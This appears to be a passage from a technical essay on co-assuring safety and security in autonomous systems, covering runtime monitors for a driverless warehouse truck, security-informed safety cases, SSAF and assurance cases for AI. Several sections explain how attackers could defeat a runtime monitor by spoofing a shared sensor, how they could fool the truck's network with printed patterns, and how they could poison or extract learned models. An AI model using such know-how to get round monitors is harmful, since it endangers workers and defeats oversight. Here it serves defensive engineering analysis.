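The backup normally has to be simple enough to verify. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), for example, it is certified in advance to keep the system within a safe region. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this advance certification with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network as well. In one of its case studies, such a system provably prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers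 sometimes issue unsafe commands.

A monitor that protects people may not keep the system working. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work focuses on immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions, and does not check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. An attacker who repeatedly triggers the monitor can halt operations across a whole warehouse without injuring anyone.

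### When both controllers trust the same sensor

The last column of the table shows what happens if an attacker adds three metres to every scanner reading. The readings still fall smoothly as the truck moves, so they look normal. The monitor calculates correctly and allows the truck to speed up to 4 m/s. By the next decision, the obstacle is 1.5 metres away. The monitor triggers full braking, but the truck hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s.

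A better network or a more reliable monitor would not have prevented this, because the network and the monitor both used the false distance. A proof about the network would not have helped either, since it guarantees the right response only to the input the network receives, which here did not match the real situation. Multiplying the network's error rate by the monitor's failure rate again assumes that the two fail independently, which is wrong when they share a sensor.

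A second distance sensor that works on a different principle and has its own connection would reveal the false three-metre reading. The monitor could then brake whenever the two readings differ by more than their normal errors. An attacker could still falsify both sensors consistently, but that is harder. The assumed braking power also needs a safety margin. If someone spills oil on the floor and halves the deceleration, a truck at 3.5 m/s needs 6.1 metres to stop instead of 3.1.

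A monitor for ACAS Xu would be harder to design than one for a truck. The truck can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and its possible next states depend on what the intruder does. Auto GCAS does not have to account for an intruder's movements because it avoids the ground, which does not move. Bak and Tran acknowledge that ACAS Xu cannot be safe against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision. A monitor's designer would therefore have to assume limits on the intruder's speed and turns. Ordinary traffic is likely to stay within well-chosen limits, but a hostile pilot may deliberately exceed them.

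## One assurance case or two: the security-informed safety case and SSAF

The proof about the driverless truck's runtime monitor holds only if the scanner measures distances correctly, the brakes work and the monitor runs the verified program. An assurance case must also support these conditions, and an attacker may undermine any of them. Researchers in Britain have developed two designs for such a case. The security-informed safety case revises a single safety case to account for attackers. The University of York's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) keeps separate safety and security arguments and links them.

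### Revising a safety case for attackers

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, start from a safety case that already exists. Their method has four steps:

1. Write out the safety case as claims, arguments and evidence.
2. Go through the claims and ask how an attacker could affect each one.
3. Look for security controls, such as access restrictions, that could supply the missing arguments and evidence.
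4. Check how those controls would change the design, and repeat the process.

The hazards stay the same, but the engineers may have to reassess how likely each one is to cause an accident. Bloomfield and colleagues work through an example device, such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump.

| Claim in the original safety case | Revision for attackers |
|---|---|
| The device delivers its service acceptably | Describe the attackers it has to withstand. Add claims that it keeps information confidential and does not help anyone attack it or other systems |
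| It will continue to do so | Cover malicious events as well as component failures, and allow for controls that weaken as attackers improve |
| The supplied device is equivalent to the one that somebody evaluated | Same wording, but the evidence must also deal with tampering in the supply chain |
| Staff have configured it correctly | Same wording, with more independent checks and tighter access to the configuration tools |
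| The developers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | Include development tools that insert malicious code or hide their findings |

Bloomfield and colleagues expect a significant part of the revised case to deal explicitly with security, and sometimes the design has to change too. They take controls from a NIST catalogue, such as separating duties and giving each account only the access it needs, which support the claim about configuration. Matching controls to claims also produces evidence of compliance with a security standard, although a listed control may still work badly in practice.

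An eight-step risk assessment runs alongside the revision. It starts with the system's scope and possible attackers and works towards specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences and those the existing analysis does not cover. British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to be hard to demonstrate for security risks. Nobody knows how often a further precaution against attacks would help, so an engineer would struggle to show that it isn't worth its cost.

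A later version of the method, in *Security Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, 2019), adds an explicit claim that the evidence is trustworthy. A test report shows only that somebody says the tests went well, and a supplier may have falsified it or left out bad results. Bloomfield admits that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". It might be reasonable to stop once an independent laboratory has repeated a sample of the tests.

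Engineers have used this approach in several industries. Bloomfield describes a security risk assessment of railways that use the European train control system. *Security-informed safety* (Bloomfield, Guerra and colleagues, 2017) applies the approach to smart devices in nuclear plants. NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, publishes a code of practice on security-informed safety for the rail industry.

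### SSAF: two arguments with links between them

Johnson and Kelly doubt that safety and security specialists can share one process. Safety engineers value openness, while security engineers may deliberately hide information. Security teams are often small, so their members cannot attend every joint meeting. SSAF therefore lets the teams work separately and sets synchronisation points where they must exchange particular information.

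Both arguments follow the same "4+1" principles, which Johnson and Kelly adapted from software safety. In the security version, the developers must:

1. define requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's vulnerabilities
2. preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into details
3. satisfy the requirements
4. identify and mitigate vulnerabilities that the software itself introduces.

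The "+1" principle is that confidence in meeting the other principles must match the software's contribution to the risk. The safety version of these principles refers to hazards instead of vulnerabilities.

The work has five steps. First, the teams agree on terms, goals and synchronisation points. Each team then models its own process in the second step and builds its own argument in the third. In the fourth, the teams link items in one argument to items in the other, and in the fifth they update the links when something changes.

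Johnson (2021) uses an insulin pump as an example in *Rise of the Robots*. One linking claim is that the developers have mitigated all identified attacks that could cause an insulin overdose and dangerously low blood sugar. Three vulnerabilities catalogued in 2016 challenge this claim: the pump and its remote control communicated without encryption, paired weakly and had no protection against someone recording and resending a message. Once the security team enters these vulnerabilities, the safety team can see from the link that it must reopen its argument about overdoses.

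The links may be wrong, so SSAF adds a separate argument about confidence. It covers, for example, whether the analysts are competent, the tools suit the task and someone has the authority to settle conflicts. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, reports from case studies that SSAF has "some utility" in linking the two fields and finding organisational gaps, but calls the evaluation partial.

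British guidance has since adopted SSAF. NCSC's *Code of Practice for Cyber Security and Safety in Engineering* (2020) announced a code, published by the IET, that aims to make safety and security teams work together effectively. One of the code's 15 principles, reproduced in Vankeirsbilck's *Co assuring Security and Safety during software Development*, is that safety and security assessments should inform each other. The teams should identify the points where they interact and state their results with a measure of confidence.

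The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a non-profit association of safety engineers, found little guidance on how to structure the joint argument. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety*, published in March 2025, extends the IET code's technical principles and uses SSAF to build a co-assurance case that covers a system from concept to disposal. According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, the group was still writing guidance on evaluating risk in mid-2025 and had paused its work on matching safety and security terms. The pause leaves a gap because SSAF begins with an agreed vocabulary.

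### A trial with a Bayesian network

Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, tried out the linking step on two widely used standards. They took 27 requirements from IEC 61508's table of software architecture techniques, which includes the row on artificial intelligence, and 21 from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products.

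They sorted the 48 requirements into seven types and linked safety and security requirements of the same type. For example, they linked the safety requirement for a guaranteed maximum response time to the security requirements on resource allocation and priority of service. They then grouped the types into three states. The system violates requirements on resources and timing in the first, on failure behaviour and recovery in the second, and on communication and trust in the third. In a fourth state, it violates none.

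The links form a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain statements joined by conditional probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a timing requirement fails with probability 0.02 when the resource allocation requirements hold and 0.6 when they are violated. If an attacker floods the processor with requests, a practitioner marks resource allocation as violated, and the estimated probability of a timing failure rises to 0.6. The safety engineer learns that timing is now doubtful without needing to understand Common Criteria. Johnson and colleagues expect this to be most useful while the system is running, when security violations can follow each other quickly.

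The trial shows that engineers can build and use such links, but not that the links are correct. The links rest on expert judgement, although Johnson and colleagues chose a method that documents the reasoning so that others can challenge it. The network does not represent time, and its four states leave out combinations of violations. It also carries information only from security to safety, whereas SSAF should work in both directions. A printed pattern that deceives a camera would probably not register in the network, because it need not violate any of the Common Criteria requirements.

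### A fragment for the truck with a runtime monitor

For the driverless truck, a joint argument could begin with the claim that the truck will not hit anyone standing or kneeling in its path, whether the danger comes from a fault or from an attacker on an agreed list. This claim depends on five others:

- The monitor's rule always leaves the truck enough room to stop.
- The scanner's distance is within 0.1 m of the true distance.
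- The brakes slow the truck by at least 2 m/s².
- The monitor is running the verified program.
- The monitor's hardware rarely fails.

The table shows evidence for these claims, along with two kinds of evidence about the neural network that drives the truck.

| Evidence | Property it serves | How an attacker could invalidate it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the braking rule | Both | Falsify the distance or weaken the brakes, so that the proof no longer applies | When the brakes, the maximum load or the rule change |
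| Constant comparison of the scanner with a different type of sensor | Both | Falsify both sensors consistently | When someone replaces a sensor or finds a way to deceive both |
| Brake tests | Safety | Damage the brakes or spill oil after the test | At the next scheduled test |
| Fingerprint check of the monitor's program | Both, since it also reveals accidental corruption | Steal the credentials for approving new versions | When someone finds a flaw in the controller or the check |
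| Failure-rate calculation for the monitor's hardware | Safety | Disable the monitor deliberately | When the hardware changes |
| Image tests of the network | Safety | Present an image unlike those in the tests | At every retraining, or when the warehouse changes |
| Specialists' search for harmful patterns | Security | Search longer or with a better method | At every retraining, or when a new attack method appears |

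The evidence about the network expires fastest, but the claim about collisions may not depend on it. Suppose the monitor's hardware develops a hidden, dangerous fault 0.002 times a year, and a technician tests it once a year. The monitor is then out of action 0.001 of the time on average. If the network makes a mistake that only the monitor can correct once in ten years, there are 0.0001 hazardous events a year. Suppose someone then hangs up a pattern that causes such a mistake every hour. Any hidden fault will now lead to a hazardous event within about an hour, so hazardous events become as frequent as the faults, at 0.002 a year. That is 20 times the original rate, but also the maximum, provided the company takes the truck out of service after the first such event.

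An engineer who uses 0.002 from the start makes no assumption about how often the network errs. The company can then retrain the network without revising the argument about collisions, as long as nobody also disables the monitor. Image tests and pattern searches still matter for a separate claim that the truck gets its work done.

The safety engineer also has to consider what happens when the monitor works. Guidance from the University of York on a vehicle with learned components warns that an attacker could trigger the emergency brake at a bad moment, such as while the vehicle is crossing a road junction. In a warehouse, an attacker might similarly make a truck stop in an emergency exit.

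### Three meanings of a single argument

People who ask for a single argument may want one top claim, one argument structure or one measure of confidence.

A single top claim works well for the truck if it is about injury, because a collision does the same harm whether a fault or an attacker caused it. It works less well if it says that the truck is "safe and secure". Bloomfield and colleagues split such a claim into issues that concern only security, only safety, or both. For the truck, stolen video concerns only security, worn brakes concern only safety, and falsified scanner readings concern both. Once it is split this way, the joint claim adds little to two separate ones.

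Johnson and colleagues observe that safety engineers are conservative about risk, while security engineers often weigh it against possible benefits. A company may sensibly accept a small chance that a competitor steals its route data in exchange for cheaper maintenance, but it can't trade off a worker's life that way.

The 4+1 principles give the safety and security teams one argument structure. This shared outline helps each team navigate the other's work, but the same step can require different reasoning. For example, both teams have to show that the developers satisfied the requirements. The safety team may use a representative sample of images, but the security team cannot, because an attacker chooses the input. The braking proof and the monitor can support both arguments, since their conclusions do not depend on why the network gave a bad command.

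An engineer can calculate a single measure of confidence for safety and security together, but it is the hardest to defend because it doesn't show which argument is weaker. Suppose a truck's safety argument has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and its security argument an 8 per cent chance. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most 10 per cent, even if the two are not independent. A truck with the figures reversed gets the same 10 per cent, although it needs better brakes or better tests instead of the better access control that the first truck needs.

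The security figure is also mostly judgement, and could jump to 50 per cent when somebody publishes a flaw. Johnson and Kelly reject a universal measure because it loses too much information about uncertainty. They suggest using likelihood to decide how much confidence to require in a system, which seems a better use for such rough numbers. The joint case could then report confidence in safety and security separately.

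### Objections and replies

A safety case has no natural place for losses that injure nobody, such as the theft of the truck's video. Bloomfield and colleagues add claims about confidentiality to cover these losses, but a safety assessor is poorly placed to judge the value of a trade secret. It seems better to leave such losses in a security case and to include confidential information in the safety case only if it would help someone cause an injury. A copy of the network meets this condition if the safety argument relies on the network, because an attacker could use the copy to search for harmful patterns.

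Johnson and Kelly also point out that the transparent argument required for certification can show attackers the system's weaknesses. SMIRK's public safety case, for example, includes the exact threshold at which the system rejects an unfamiliar pedestrian. Publishing that threshold is harmless for a research prototype in a simulator, but it would help someone attack a production car.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest issuing the case at different levels of detail for different readers, and SSAF includes steps to restrict what the teams share. Secrecy prevents outside experts from reading the case and correcting its errors, and it does little against insiders. The truck's manufacturer could publish its claims and the braking proof, but show the details of its access controls only to an independent assessor.

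Confidence in security also decays faster, as the conflict over patching showed. Suppose that weaknesses relevant to the truck's monitor come to light once in two years on average, at a constant rate. The probability that none has appeared after t years is

e^(−0.5t),

which is 61 per cent after one year and 37 per cent after two. To keep the chance of an unreviewed weakness below 10 per cent, the security team would have to review its argument at least every 11 weeks. A constant rate is a doubtful assumption here, as it is for attacks, so the team should also review the argument whenever a supplier announces a flaw.

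Bloomfield therefore recommends a "living" safety case that follows changes in threats and in the strength of controls. BSI advises organisations to reassess the previous assurance case when they upgrade or maintain a system. But reopening an approved safety case every 11 weeks takes a lot of work. Separate arguments have an advantage here, because the security team can revise its own without disturbing the safety case, as long as the conclusions the safety case relies on still hold. The safety case should state in advance what happens if they don't. For instance, the truck might have to stay parked until the supplier has repaired the scanner.

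Finally, Johnson and Kelly argue that unified methods ignore how projects work, and that this is why none has been widely adopted. This criticism applies less to the security-informed safety case than to a new joint process, because the security-informed case adds to a document that railways and nuclear plants must already produce. SSAF has not shown wide adoption either, so the criticism gives little reason to choose one over the other.

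### How organisations practise co-assurance

In *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, Mohamad (2023) studied what companies need from a security assurance case. Working with two large vehicle manufacturers, Mohamad identified 13 uses for one, spread across a product's life and involving many roles. Thirteen regulations, standards and best-practice documents from major car markets, including the EU, the US and China, also require or suggest such cases, and ISO/SAE 21434 is among those that require them.

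A review of the research literature found many methods for building security cases, but none that adequately met the industry's needs. The methods also lacked ways to check the quality of a finished case. Mohamad's method, CASCADE, starts from the assets that need protection and builds quality checks into the case. Security experts at a vehicle manufacturer judged that it would fit their development process. Their opinion is encouraging, but it doesn't show that CASCADE makes vehicles more secure.

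Mohamad also assessed CASCADE for a large medical device manufacturer and connected it to safety by bringing information from the company's risk assessment matrix into the security case. Information went from safety to security, the direction the Bayesian network trial did not cover. The company would have needed a new role and changes to its design reviews.

The finding most relevant to SSAF is that safety-critical companies mostly leave security evidence to individual teams, with no framework for the whole organisation. Their difficulties are more organisational than technical. Linking a security test to a safety claim is of little use if nobody outside the team that ran the test can find the results.

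British defence has had similar difficulties. *Cyber Security Advisory* (4 November 2025) reports no examples of a tool or practice for integrating safety and human factors with the Ministry of Defence's approach to security. It mentions the SCSC's work but finds that interest in co-assurance is "not yet manifest as useful tools and practice" in UK defence.

To create an example, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) hired a supplier to extend CAIRIS, an open-source tool for managing security requirements. The extended tool lets specialists record tasks, hazards, security risks and requirements in one model, and supports STPA. Dstl tested it on a fictional project, a software plug-in for tracking deliveries by a military drone.

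After about a week's work with the tool, the supplier had written 26 general user requirements, 23 on human factors and safety, and 8 on security. Dstl compared them with a list of considerations it had prepared. The requirements covered none of the considerations on military doctrine, 50 per cent of those on training, 69 per cent of those on equipment and all of those on organisation. The advisory attributes the gaps to time management, quality assurance and limited access to defence expertise. The exercise had no separate teams for comparison, so it cannot show whether the shared tool helped.

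The teams need agreed points of contact. For example, the plug-in's specification called for the drone to detect false GPS signals, a requirement the plug-in could not meet. Some requirements like this went unnoticed while several people worked in the tool at once. The advisory recommends passing them to whoever is responsible for the wider system. It also recommends specifying the competence people need to use such a process, much as SSAF does in its argument about confidence.

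Teaching material on security-informed safety is still in preparation. In *Topic Guide Updates*, Martin describes plans by CyBOK, a project that sets out the core knowledge of cyber security, to produce a guide to the subject and offer grants of up to £5,000 each to develop related resources.

### Assurance cases for AI systems

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why traditional safety cases fit AI poorly. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, and evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with. An outside company may also update the model without telling the system's owner. If the truck's network came from such a company, the image tests in the fragment could become invalid without anyone in the warehouse knowing.

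They respond with a set of reusable templates. One is for arguing that the new system is no worse than what it replaces. The truck's manufacturer could compare it with human forklift drivers, whose accident records provide a baseline. The comparison would not cover attacks, because a printed pattern that causes the network to make errors has no effect on a human driver.

Lee and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. This example is of little help for machinery, where much of the argument can rest on the physics of braking. Yu and colleagues observe that most research on argument patterns is meant to make them reusable across similar systems. The truck fragment should be easy to reuse, since its braking argument doesn't depend on the network, though each warehouse would need its own list of attackers.

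Johnson also applied SSAF to an autonomous infusion pump with a learned component, linking attacks to two hazards, incorrect treatment and a forced handover to the human operator. The new threats include data poisoning, deceptive inputs and repeated queries that extract information from the model. A forced handover can be dangerous, even though designers often treat handing over to a person as the safe option. An attacker who triggers it on many pumps at once could leave a nurse with more patients than they can look after.

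Johnson does not say when the safety and security teams should synchronise. Lee and colleagues want to connect safety claims to live measurements, which suggests one answer. The truck could count how often the monitor overrides the network and alert both teams if the count changes sharply. A rise might mean that the warehouse has changed, the latest retraining went wrong or someone has hung up a pattern. A fall could be worse, because a scanner that falsely reports longer distances would make the monitor intervene less often. The count should therefore be checked against a sensor that the monitor does not use.
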